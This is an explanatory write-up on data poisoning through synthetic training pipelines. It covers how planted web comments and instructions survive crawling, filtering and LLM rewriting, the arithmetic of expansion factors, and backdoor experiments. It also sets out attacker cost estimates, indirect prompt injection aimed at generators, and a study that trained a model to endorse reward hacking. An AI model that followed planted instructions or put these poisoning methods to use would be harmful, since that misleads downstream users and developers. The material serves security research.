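# Poisoning the source documents behind synthetic training data

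## How source documents become synthetic training data

Synthetic training data is text that a model wrote and that developers use to train a language model. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across very large amounts of text. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) describes how developers began with books and Wikipedia, moved on to hundreds of gigabytes of scraped web pages, and then to filtered collections that cover most of the crawlable web. With little usable text left to collect, they started using models to write more.

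The model that writes synthetic text is the generator, and the material it works from is the seed, which is very often a web page. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing selected web documents. The largest model in the family trained on 17 trillion tokens in all. A generator can also write from scratch. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) divides its corpus into natural text, "semi-synthetic" text such as augmented web pages, and fully synthetic tasks and solutions. Text written from scratch has no source page to tamper with, although the generator may itself have learned from tampered text.

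Anyone can publish a web page, and strangers can comment on many of them. An adversary who wants to influence a future model can therefore plant text in the source documents and hope that the model writing the synthetic data carries it into the training data.

### One page through a rewriting pipeline

Rewriting means having a generator paraphrase a document while keeping its content. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP). The paper reported that WRAP made pre-training (the long first phase of learning from raw text) about three times as fast on its web data.

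For example, a parent might write a blog post about repainting a nursery, and an adversary might comment that Halvorn, a fictional brand, is the only paint safe to use in a closed room.

A crawler downloads the page. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training collections, keeps the raw HTML, and an extraction tool then removes menus and code to leave plain text. Filters then remove unwanted pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the filters of Dolma 3, an open corpus. They drop pages that come from blocked addresses, are the wrong length, contain too much repetition, get less than a 0.65 probability of being English from a classifier, or fall below a quality threshold for their topic. These filters grade each page as a whole, so if a well-written post about nursery paint passes, the comments on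 the page pass too.

Maini and colleagues did not need these stages because they started from C4, a ready-made collection of web text. They split it into passages of at most 300 tokens because they had noticed that a model often lost information when rephrasing longer ones. If the nursery page is split this way, the Halvorn comment probably reaches the generator alone or with a few other comments, without the article that gave it context.

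The generator was Mistral-7B, a small open model trained to follow instructions, used without further training. Each prompt asked it to rephrase a passage in one of four ways: so that a toddler would understand, in the style of Wikipedia, in terse scholarly language, or as questions and answers. The passage followed the request in the same stream of text, after a colon. In the Wikipedia style, the planted comment might become a sober statement that Halvorn is the only interior paint suitable for unventilated rooms. The new version would have better spelling, no exclamation marks, and no sign that the claim came from a stranger in a comment thread.

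Maini and colleagues then filtered the output only for stock openings such as "here's a paraphrase". Their script removed the opening or, if it could not, discarded the paraphrase. It did not check whether a paraphrase matched its source or was factually correct.

The last step is to mix the synthetic text with original text. WRAP combines the two one to one, so that the trained model can still handle typos and other messy text. Niklaus and colleagues use the same ratio by default, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a recipe that keeps the original documents even in the stream meant for synthetic text. When the originals are kept, the adversary's comment remains in the training data even if the generator removed it from the rewritten version.

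Paraphrases vary in how closely they follow their source. In one before-and-after pair printed by Maini and colleagues, the source is a turkey burger recipe that breaks off at the seasoning, and the rewrite continues it and adds cooking times. Another source page invites people to take a survey on stress at work and asks them to fill it in only if they have work experience. Mistral-7B paraphrased that instruction, as the developers wanted, turning it into a remark about who would be able to respond accurately.

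Rewriting may also correct errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, compared with 40.6% for one trained on both rewrites and original pages and 34.1% for one trained only on original pages. Maini and colleagues suggest that the generator may fix misconceptions as it rephrases. Their guess is about popular errors, which are probably debunked many times in the generator's training data, but that data contains nothing about Halvorn.

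Later work puts more emphasis on staying faithful to the source. *RePro* (2025) trains a rewriter by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing better than the source and for preserving the source's meaning, structure and length. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also rewards faithfulness, and describes rephrasing as a way to keep the meaning while removing noisy spans left by web scraping. By that standard, a rewriter should remove a garbled string but keep a false claim written in clean English.

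Developers have little reason to pay for a larger rewriting model. Niklaus and colleagues found no benefit from using models much above a billion parameters. In one comparison, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced better training data than the 27-billion-parameter version (15.31 against 14.76 on their averaged benchmark score). A smaller model presumably encodes fewer facts that would help it detect a false claim in a source document.

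### Three other ways into the generator

Expansion turns one seed into several new documents, questions or dialogues. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that matches each web document with instruction templates and writes instruction-and-answer pairs from it, keeping about three per document on average. From the nursery page, such a pipeline might produce the question "Which paint can I use in a room without windows?" with an answer that names Halvorn. The pair does not include the page, so a model trained on the pair learns to give one commenter's opinion as an assistant's answer.

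A source can also go into the generator's prompt as an example of what the output should look like. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "seed expansion" for growing a small set of examples or instructions into a large corpus. SYNTRA, the system in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026), works partly this way. Its user supplies a collection of documents and a few sample pairs, each a search query with a document that answers it, and the generator writes more queries like those in the samples.

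Suppose a developer copies three answers from a public forum as samples of good household advice, and the adversary wrote one of them and ended it with a plug for Halvorn. The generator may then end its own answers about plumbing or gardening with product plugs, because it can carry a pattern from a sample over to other subjects. Some pipelines, however, never show the sample to the model that writes the final text. CodecLM, one of the pipelines described in the survey, first reduces each seed instruction to labels such as task type and difficulty, then generates from the labels. The Halvorn plug would survive only if a label recorded it.

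Finally, a pipeline can fetch a document and give it to the generator to base its answer on. This is retrieval-augmented generation, which chatbots that search the web also use. Suppose a developer wants an answer to "How long should I air a freshly painted room?" The search step returns the nursery page, and the answer repeats the adversary's claim. The planted page has to rank well for the question, which is harder than being in the corpus, but a page that ranks well for many questions can shape many answers. *HSS-Synth* (2026), on data for the humanities and social sciences, describes a similar method in which the grounding document is the seed itself. The prompt contains a task, a human-written reference document, and an instruction to follow the task wherever the two conflict in content. That rule keeps answers on topic but would not stop a false detail that fits the task.

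### Planted content and planted instructions

Poison, in this setting, is content that an adversary plants so that a model trained on it, or on text derived from it, behaves as the adversary wants. The standard glossary from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning more broadly, as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Synthetic data is a special case because the downstream model trains on the generator's output, which may contain none of the text the adversary wrote.

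Some poison affects a model's answers without needing a special cue. If the Halvorn claim succeeds, the downstream model recommends Halvorn to anyone who asks about paint. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. For example, a model might give sound advice on paint to everyone except people whose question contains a rare made-up word. Backdoors are hard to find by testing, because a tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model. They are also harder to plant through paraphrased documents, because the rewrite has to preserve both the trigger and its link to the behaviour.

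All of this is planted content, which succeeds when the generator repeats it. An adversary can also plant instructions for the generator to obey. The nursery page might include a line asking any AI system that processes it to praise Halvorn in whatever it writes next. If the generator paraphrases that line, as Mistral-7B did with the survey notice, the adversary gains little. If it complies, this is a prompt injection, in which the model treats text inside the material as an order from its operator. NIST calls it "indirect" prompt injection when the text arrives through an outside document.

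The basic weakness, according to NIST, is that language models do not receive data and instructions in separate channels. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between the two inside a prompt. A WRAP-style request followed by a pasted passage puts instructions and data together in this way.

Planted instructions can in principle do more than planted content, because the output need not resemble the source. An attacker could use one sentence on a page about paint to request falsehoods about medicine, and a filter that searches source pages for medical falsehoods would find none. Planted instructions are also more fragile, since they work only if the generator follows them.

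NIST classifies attackers by what they control, and it distinguishes control of training data from control of resources, which are documents that a model takes in while running. A generator's source page fits both categories because it is a resource when the generator processes it, and the generator's output later becomes training data.

### The adversary's powers

Graf and colleagues assume an adversary with modest means and the same web access as any visitor or site owner. The adversary can write on public pages, post comments in bulk with ordinary browser automation, and run publicly released filtering tools on a draft before posting it. The adversary does not know which pages a crawler will collect and cannot see or edit the developer's code, data, infrastructure or model weights, so any influence is indirect and probabilistic. The adversary may want to reach the model's future users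 with a claim or recommendation, or to make the model worse.

Rewriting adds more choices that the adversary cannot see, such as the generator, the wording of the prompt and the number of rewrites per page. Published recipes reveal some of these. Maini and colleagues print their prompts, Niklaus and colleagues released theirs with the generation code, and both groups used generators that anyone can download. An adversary could test an attack on their own copy of such a pipeline, much as Graf and colleagues imagine for filters.

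Laboratory studies often assume a more powerful attacker who can put poison directly into the training set. They test what the poison does once it is there, not whether an outsider could have put it there.

### What a rewriting step can do to poison

Rewriting a poisoned document can remove the poison's effect, so that the downstream model behaves as if nobody had planted anything. It can also launder the poison, which means that recognisable marks such as odd phrasing or the format of a comment disappear but the effect remains. A developer who searches the synthetic corpus for the adversary's original wording finds nothing in either case, so laundering can be mistaken for removal.

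Poison is diluted when its share of the data falls and amplified when its count or share rises. Both can happen at once. Suppose 10 pages in a corpus of 10,000 carry the Halvorn claim. A generator rewrites every page once, and the claim survives in 6 of those 10 rewrites, a survival rate of 60%. If the originals are kept, 16 of the 20,000 documents now carry the claim. Its count rose from 10 to 16, while its share fell from 0.10% to 0.08%. If the pipeline gives priority to pages on home repair and makes five documents from each (an expansion factor of five), both numbers may rise. Training a model is the only way to find out whether it responds to the count or the share.

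Pipeline documents provide the figures needed to calculate how many synthetic documents one source could become, assuming the poison survives. Measurements on web crawls estimate how often planted text gets through collection and filtering. Rewriting tests measure a survival rate by running poisoned passages through a generator and counting what is left. These tests alone cannot distinguish removal from laundering, because a judge looking for the original claim or trigger may miss poison that still influences a model in another form.

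To test whether poisoned source documents affect a downstream model, researchers have to train one and measure the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which it shows the planted behaviour. Training is expensive, so these experiments tend to use small models or short training runs. Compliance tests count how often a model follows instructions planted in a document it was only supposed to process. Evidence on retrieved sources comes from question-answering systems, although their answers go to a reader rather than into a training set.

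Propagation experiments begin a step earlier, with an upstream model (the one that will generate the data) that has been trained on poisoned data. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) measures the infection rate, which is the share of the generator's output that contains the planted content. The seeds can be clean in this setting, and the experiments test whether ordinary requests ever lead the generator to produce that content.

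## How many training documents one planted source can become

A page that reaches a generator can become one training document, four, or several hundred, depending on the recipe. Developers usually describe in their technical reports where the seeds came from and how much text the generator produced, which is often enough to work out an expansion factor.

### Expansion factors in published pipelines

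The easiest case is FinePhrase, an open dataset that Niklaus and colleagues built from their own findings. According to its documentation page, Hugging Face's *finephrase*, the pipeline turned 339,347,842 web documents into 1,354,044,711 outputs, or 3.99 per document. The generator, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SmolLM2, had four prompts, one each for a maths word problem with a solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, and a step-by-step tutorial.

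If the nursery page went through this pipeline, the questions and the tutorial would probably recommend Halvorn. The maths problem might be about how many tins of Halvorn cover four walls, which would keep the brand name but lose the claim about safety. The survival rate of a pipeline like this is therefore an average over formats, and the same sentence may survive much more often in some formats than in others.

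NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a larger operation, for a model trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only the web pages that its classifiers graded as high quality. For this model it also rephrased pages of the next grade down, taken from 110 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2025, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. It used five prompts, which produce question-and-answer pairs, a textbook-style passage, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase and a list of key facts. One page can therefore become up to five documents, even without the top grade. NVIDIA also translated pages from nine other languages into English and rephrased the best of them with four of the five prompts, so a page planted in Polish could reach the English training data.

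A source code file can become even more kinds of training documents. NVIDIA had a generator rewrite all of its raw Python files in a cleaner style and translate them into C++. It also used newly collected code as seeds for question-and-answer pairs, teacher-student dialogues, and mock code reviews. A flaw that someone planted in one public Python file could turn up in several of these documents.

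In other pipelines the seed is smaller than a page. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model with a midtraining stage, a shorter run on selected data after the main pre-training. More than half of the 100 billion tokens in that stage are synthetic. For one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote pairs of posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions, producing 370 million documents. A stranger's comment is half of each seed, and an error in it may become the answer marked as correct.

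The highest expansion factor in *Olmo 3* is for a maths dataset. The developers started with the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a well-known benchmark, and used a generator to write 100 similar problems for each. They then generated a Python solution to every new problem and two conversations about that solution. This would give 300 documents per original problem, but the published totals (729,000 and 1.42 million documents) work out to about 287. An outsider would have trouble altering a problem in MATH itself. But if a developer expanded sample questions from a public forum in the same way, one planted question would become a few hundred training documents.

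A pipeline can also give a seed very little influence. For a set of science questions, NVIDIA had a generator read each document and write a difficult question that could be answered without it. The generator then answered the question without seeing the document again, so a false claim in the document could get into the training example only through the wording of the question. About 4.5 million documents produced 4.3 million examples. For a companion dataset, NVIDIA copied a chunk of the source into each output and added short questions and answers, so a planted sentence in that chunk would survive word for word.

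Some reports give only token totals, which aren't enough to work out how many training documents each source became. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* gives a total of 6.5 trillion rephrased web tokens, produced with a method that builds on *BeyondWeb* (2025). *BeyondWeb* mentions a collection of billions of documents suitable for rephrasing. If the tokens came from five billion documents, each would account for 1,300 tokens on average, which could be one long rewrite or several short ones.

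Not every generated document reaches a model. The Olmo developers used 101 million of their 370 million Reddit documents. They also used 10.6 million of the 972 million question-and-answer documents that NVIDIA had made from web pages, so each of those had about a 1% chance of selection. But developers can multiply a page without a generator. In the main pre-training phase of Olmo 3, the Olmo developers discarded the lowest-quality 40% of web text on each topic and repeated the best text up to seven times. A planted page that scored well enough would appear more times through repetition than through FinePhrase's rewrites.

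### What developers check afterwards

The checks that developers describe running on generated text are designed for problems other than poisoning. The Olmo team tested a candidate dataset by mixing 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, training a model further on the mixture, and comparing its benchmark scores with those of a model that had only web text. A few thousand documents that praise one brand of paint would not change those scores. The team also removed documents that shared runs of words with benchmark questions, but that method requires knowing what text to look for, and developers do not know what an adversary has written. The team came closest to checking content when it filtered reasoning transcripts from existing datasets, partly by checking verifiable claims and safety.

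NVIDIA checked its rewritten Python for syntax errors and ran a linter, a program that flags poor style and likely mistakes. A function that secretly copies passwords to another server can pass both checks. Niklaus and colleagues state that they did not filter by topic, and that the content of FinePhrase follows the distribution of FineWeb, the web collection they rewrote. They also had little reason to be strict about individual outputs. Only 68% of 1,000 sampled maths outputs from SmolLM2 contained a complete solution, yet models trained on SmolLM2's data were better than models trained on data from another generator that followed the format every time.

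An audit for overlap with benchmarks found 735 matching documents per billion tokens in the rewritten text, against 841 in the web source. The generator may have left out some benchmark questions, or reworded them enough that they no longer matched. Likewise, if a search for an adversary's wording found fewer matches in the rewritten text, the generator might have dropped the planted content or only reworded it.

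After NVIDIA had begun training a model, it found that its quality classifiers had given high scores to uninformative translated pages, including everyday conversations and advertisements. Advertisements are about the closest thing in ordinary web text to the Halvorn comment. NVIDIA ran another filter before releasing the dataset and removed about 10.6% of the tokens, apparently too late for the model already in training.

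Niklaus and colleagues do not mention poisoning in their main text, nor does *Olmo 3* in its account of midtraining or *Nemotron 3 Nano* in its account of pre-training data. The organisations behind these papers may still screen for it, since developers have good reasons not to publish their security measures, but outsiders cannot assume that they do.

### One background text and 56,000 documents

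A single source expands into the most documents in synthetic-document training, where developers generate a whole corpus about one idea to make a model believe it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) wanted a model to regard reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) as acceptable. They started from one background text, written with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about a fictional world where researchers had come to see such exploits as useful for AI safety.

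The pipeline extracted key facts from that text. Another Claude model listed suitable types of document for each fact, such as a historical overview. The pipeline then generated ideas for each type, with filtering at both steps to keep the lists varied. A third, cheaper Claude model wrote a document for each idea. This produced about 56,000 documents containing 200 million tokens. A second corpus, which linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning, contained about 19,000 documents.

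The number of documents grows quickly because each level multiplies the one before. For example, 50 facts with 40 document types per fact and 28 ideas per type would give 56,000 documents. Altering one fact in the background text would then change the main subject of 1,120 of them.

Expansion can also make a claim look better supported. Jose and Stastny print a sample document that was generated from a single fact about a fictional monograph. It is a magazine essay dated 2035, with made-up quotes from several experts, made-up projects at real companies, and a made-up evaluation in which safety incidents fell by 61%. A model trained on thousands of such documents learns the same claim from what look like many independent sources.

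Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on an equal mix of synthetic documents and ordinary pre-training text. Afterwards, the model endorsed reward hacking much more often than before, even when questioners argued against it. Contrary to their hopes, when they then trained the model to reward hack, it became more broadly misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

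O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used the same proportions in a related experiment, with 300 million synthetic tokens and 300 million ordinary ones. In both studies, synthetic documents containing the planted idea made up half of the training text at that stage, so the results cannot show what 56,000 documents would do among trillions of tokens. Neither group took its idea from an outsider. An adversary would have to influence the background text, which might be possible if a developer drafted it from web pages.

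### From poisoned seeds to poisoned outputs

Suppose a pipeline takes in N seeds, and a share p of them are poisoned. On average it makes k_p outputs from each poisoned seed and k_c from each clean one. The poison survives in a share s of the outputs that come from poisoned seeds. The number of outputs that carry the poison is then

count = N · p · s · k_p

The pipeline makes N · p · k_p outputs from poisoned seeds and N · (1 − p) · k_c from clean ones. Dividing the count by the sum of these two cancels N and gives the poisoned share of the output, q:

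q = p · s · k_p / (p · k_p + (1 − p) · k_c)

When p is small, nearly all outputs come from clean seeds, so the denominator is close to k_c and q is about p · s · k_p / k_c.

If the pipeline makes the same number of outputs from every seed, k_p and k_c cancel and the poison's share of the output is p · s. Because s cannot be greater than 1, such a pipeline cannot raise that share, however many rewrites it makes. But the number of poisoned documents still exceeds the number of poisoned seeds when s · k_p is greater than 1, which with four rewrites per page means a survival rate above 25%.

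If 1,300 of 1,000,000 web documents are poisoned and a generator rewrites each document four times, the poisoned documents produce 5,200 rewrites. At a survival rate of 0.653, 3,396 of these rewrites carry the poison, and at a rate of 0.012, 62 do. The starting share of 0.13% comes from a field measurement on web crawls, and the two survival rates come from tests that put planted text through a rewriting model.

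| Training data | Documents in total | Poisoned at s = 0.653 | Poisoned at s = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1,000,000 | 1,300 (0.13%) | 1,300 (0.13%) |
| Rewrites only | 4,000,000 | 3,396 (0.085%) | 62 (0.0016%) |
| Rewrites and originals | 5,000,000 | 4,696 (0.094%) | 1,362 (0.027%) |

At the higher rate, rewriting increases the number of poisoned documents but lowers their share of the training data. At the lower rate, it reduces both, but only if the developer discards the original documents.

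The last row of the table follows from adding one copy of every original to both parts of the formula:

q = p · (1 + s · k_p) / (1 + p · k_p + (1 − p) · k_c)

If each page gets four rewrites and the original stays in the data, the poisoned share can't fall below a fifth of what it was, even if none of the rewrites carry the poison. The recipe in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* includes the originals in both of its data streams, so a single pass through both would double the number of original poisoned pages to 2,600.

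Developers who mix original and synthetic text half and half, as Niklaus and colleagues do by default, set the proportions by tokens. If poisoned and clean documents are about the same length, the poison's share of the mixture is the average of its shares in the two halves. In the example, the mixture is 0.107% poison at the higher survival rate and 0.066% at the lower one. Even if the generator removed almost all the poison, the share in the mixture would still be about half the share in the original text.

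This assumes that the two halves come from the same pages, but they don't have to. Niklaus and colleagues also rewrote pages that a classifier had rated low in educational value and mixed the rewrites with high-quality originals. A model trained on that mixture averaged 12.99 on their benchmarks, compared with 11.82 for one trained on the high-quality originals alone. A developer who acts on this result will feed the generator pages that the filter would have rejected for direct use. An adversary's page that is too crude to enter the training data directly might therefore enter it after being rewritten.

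### When some seeds get more rewrites than others

Real pipelines seldom treat all seeds alike, so the ratio of k_p to k_c matters. Suppose the generator rewrites only the best quarter of the pages, four times each. The average clean page then yields one output. If the adversary has written all 1,300 planted pages well enough to land in the best quarter, each of them still yields four. At a survival rate of 0.653, that leaves 3,396 poisoned documents, the same number as under uniform rewriting. But the pipeline now makes only about 1,004,000 outputs, so the poison's share is 0.34%, more than double what it was.

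At the higher survival rate, a poisoned seed must produce about 1.5 times as many outputs as a clean one to raise the poisoned share above the original 0.13%. At the lower rate, it must produce about 93 times as many, which is unlikely with ordinary web rewriting.

A planted page can gain such an advantage from quality scores or from a search for variety. NVIDIA chose 4.5 million documents for its science questions from about 14 million candidates, taking from each topic in turn so that crowded subjects did not fill all the places. This method gives a page on an obscure subject a better chance of selection than a page on a popular one. If the obscure page were certain to be selected, its chance would be roughly three times the average.

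The survival rate also falls with every generation step. The poison in a planted Polish page, for example, has to survive translation and then rephrasing. If each step kept the poison 65.3% of the time, independently of the other, 42.6% of the final documents would carry it. Longer chains therefore put the adversary at a disadvantage unless the number of outputs grows faster than the survival rate falls.

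The poison's share of all tokens can fall less than its share of documents if rewriting shortens the documents but not the planted sentence, because the sentence then takes up more of each rewrite that keeps it. Rewrites in the megadocs study averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the web collection that supplied the originals averaged 1,243.

### Whether the count or the share matters

Common operations on a dataset can change the number of poisoned documents without changing their share of the data, or the reverse. Using a random quarter of a synthetic pool cuts the count to a quarter but keeps the expected share the same, while adding a billion clean pages lowers only the share. A developer can't tell how much either operation improves safety without knowing whether the effect on the downstream model depends on the count or the share.

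Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this for a backdoor. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget well. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

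Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

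With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack with 250 documents worked about equally well across model sizes, even though their share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues then tried other backdoors on a smaller scale. They continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The same held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

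If the number of poisoned documents is what matters, the dilution in the worked example gives little protection. At a survival rate of 0.653 and four rewrites per page, an adversary would need 96 source pages to produce 250 poisoned rewrites, or 70 if the developer also keeps the originals. At a rate of 0.012, they would need 5,209 pages, or 239 with the originals kept. These figures are not a forecast, because they assume that a rewritten document teaches the backdoor as well as the documents Souly and colleagues inserted directly. A competent rewriter would probably delete several hundred random tokens, and it might change the trigger as well.

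The number 250 also comes from one kind of backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested only this kind across the full range of model sizes, partly because they could measure it without further training. They describe their backdoors as a narrow subset, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison and whether a backdoor from pre-training would outlast realistic safety training. In their own experiments, the backdoor in the language-switching models slowly weakened when they kept training on clean text alone. Other researchers have found an attack whose success depends on the poison's share of the data rather than its count.

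A planted claim differs from all of these backdoors because it has no trigger. In the gibberish experiments, only the poisoned documents contained evidence about what should follow the trigger. But many web pages about ventilation and paint fumes recommend brands other than Halvorn. Each of those pages is evidence against the planted claim, and a larger training set contains more of them. The share of poisoned pages among all pages on the subject may therefore matter a good deal for a claim, and the results from the 72 models don't show how many Halvorn documents would be enough.

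## Field measurements of planted text in web crawls

Before a generator can repeat planted text, a crawler has to collect the page, an extraction tool has to keep the text, and the developer's filters have to pass it. Researchers have measured some of these steps by planting text in copies of real pages and by searching crawls for text that other people had planted.

### Expired domains and timed edits

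Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already edit the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could gain that access.

An attacker could plant images in some web datasets by buying expired web addresses. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M were released as lists of links with captions, so anyone training on the images had to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' addresses had expired, and whoever bought one could serve any picture from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets. They bought a few addresses for each dataset, returned only error messages, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

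They also checked whether anyone had already done this, by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found one, which a domain squatter was using to show advertisements.

Another way to plant text is to edit Wikipedia just before it is copied. Wikipedia regularly publishes a full copy of itself, and developers train on the copy instead of the live site. The copying process goes through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A false sentence inserted just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer deletes it from the site minutes later. Using 18 months of edit records, they estimated that an attacker could get text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits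 themselves, and they note that bans and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Expired addresses matter less for the pages that most generators use, because Common Crawl stores the text of each page it visits and developers work from the stored copy. But Carlini and colleagues thought Common Crawl would be harder to protect than the other collections. The web as a whole has no moderators to catch bad edits, as Wikipedia does, and a page can legitimately change in almost any way between visits.

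### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues studied the situation of the nursery page, where an adversary writes on someone else's site. Their method, HalfLife, estimates how likely it is that text planted this way ends up in a training corpus:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release for signs of comment software to estimate how many pages an outsider can write on. They found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the real comments in archived pages with planted question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction tool used to build Dolma 3. The tool kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases.

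The filters removed far more, leaving only about 5.5% of the pages. Rule-based filters for things like length and repetition passed 28.8%, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that remained. A further filter for duplicate documents made no difference because it compares whole pages, and two different articles don't count as duplicates when the same comment appears under both.

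| Step | Share that passes | Pages remaining from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,446 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,844 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). This is the share of crawled pages that would carry poison into the corpus if an adversary commented on every page that has comments. No real campaign would come close to that, so the figure measures how exposed the corpus is to this route rather than how much poison it now contains.

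This figure is also a share of pages before filtering, and the filters discard most clean pages too. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed. If ordinary pages pass at about the same rate, the poisoned share of the filtered corpus would be close to 2% in this extreme case. Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, but the comparison is loose because the Wikipedia share is measured after filtering.

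To estimate how many comments an adversary would need to post, Graf and colleagues divide a target of 250 documents, taken from Souly and colleagues' experiments, by the inclusion probability and get roughly 190,000 pages. That calculation includes pages with no comments. An adversary who posts only where comments are possible has a success rate of 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and would need about 6,300 comments, provided that the comments stay up and the crawler visits every page. Choosing English-language sites should reduce the number further, since the language filter alone removes about 60% of the pages that reach it.

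A developer can also raise the inclusion probability from 0.13% to about 0.28% by skipping the quality filter for pages that a generator will rewrite. Niklaus and colleagues' results might encourage developers to do this.

Graf and colleagues expected that an adversary might improve a comment's odds of surviving the filters by revising it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write comments for various goals, such as false medical claims and slurs on public figures. After each attempt, they told the model whether the comment had survived and had it try again. Survival did not improve significantly over successive rounds, probably because the filters score the whole page and a few dozen words barely affect the score, whatever their content. In one of the printed examples, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia was on a page that scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its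 topic.

#### Why advertisements do not get in

Anyone can buy advertisements to put text on other people's pages, but that text may not end up in a web crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A browser fills these by running a script when the page loads, but Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

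They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser that does run scripts. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page. Readable text appeared in 5.6% of slots, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was either topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show or stray program code. The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text and which a crawler would presumably collect like any other article.

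#### What the simulation leaves out

Graf and colleagues made these measurements on saved pages. They posted no comments on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites and their users. They did post automatically, without an account, to their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. But those installations used default settings, whereas real sites often add spam filters or hold comments for approval, and a saved page doesn't show whether they do.

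The 3.4% also counts pages where only registered users can comment. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that visitors could post without creating an account on 84,429 (23%). If an adversary could use only those pages, and they survived filtering as often as the others, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%.

The filter results come from one pipeline, Dolma 3, and another developer's filters could be stricter or looser. Filtering is the smallest of the three factors after the 3.4%, so a different filtering rate would change the estimate considerably.

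### Instructions already hidden in web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for instructions to language models that other people had already put online. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection, so two reviewers labelled the matches, handling near-identical cases in groups and the rest individually. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million searched.

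Site operators had placed 80.6% of these on their own sites. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, for example by posting a job advertisement. Only 1.8%, on 127 pages, came from users posting in places such as comment threads. Users can therefore plant text through comments, the route Graf and colleagues describe, but hardly anyone seems to have done so, at least not with recognisable phrases.

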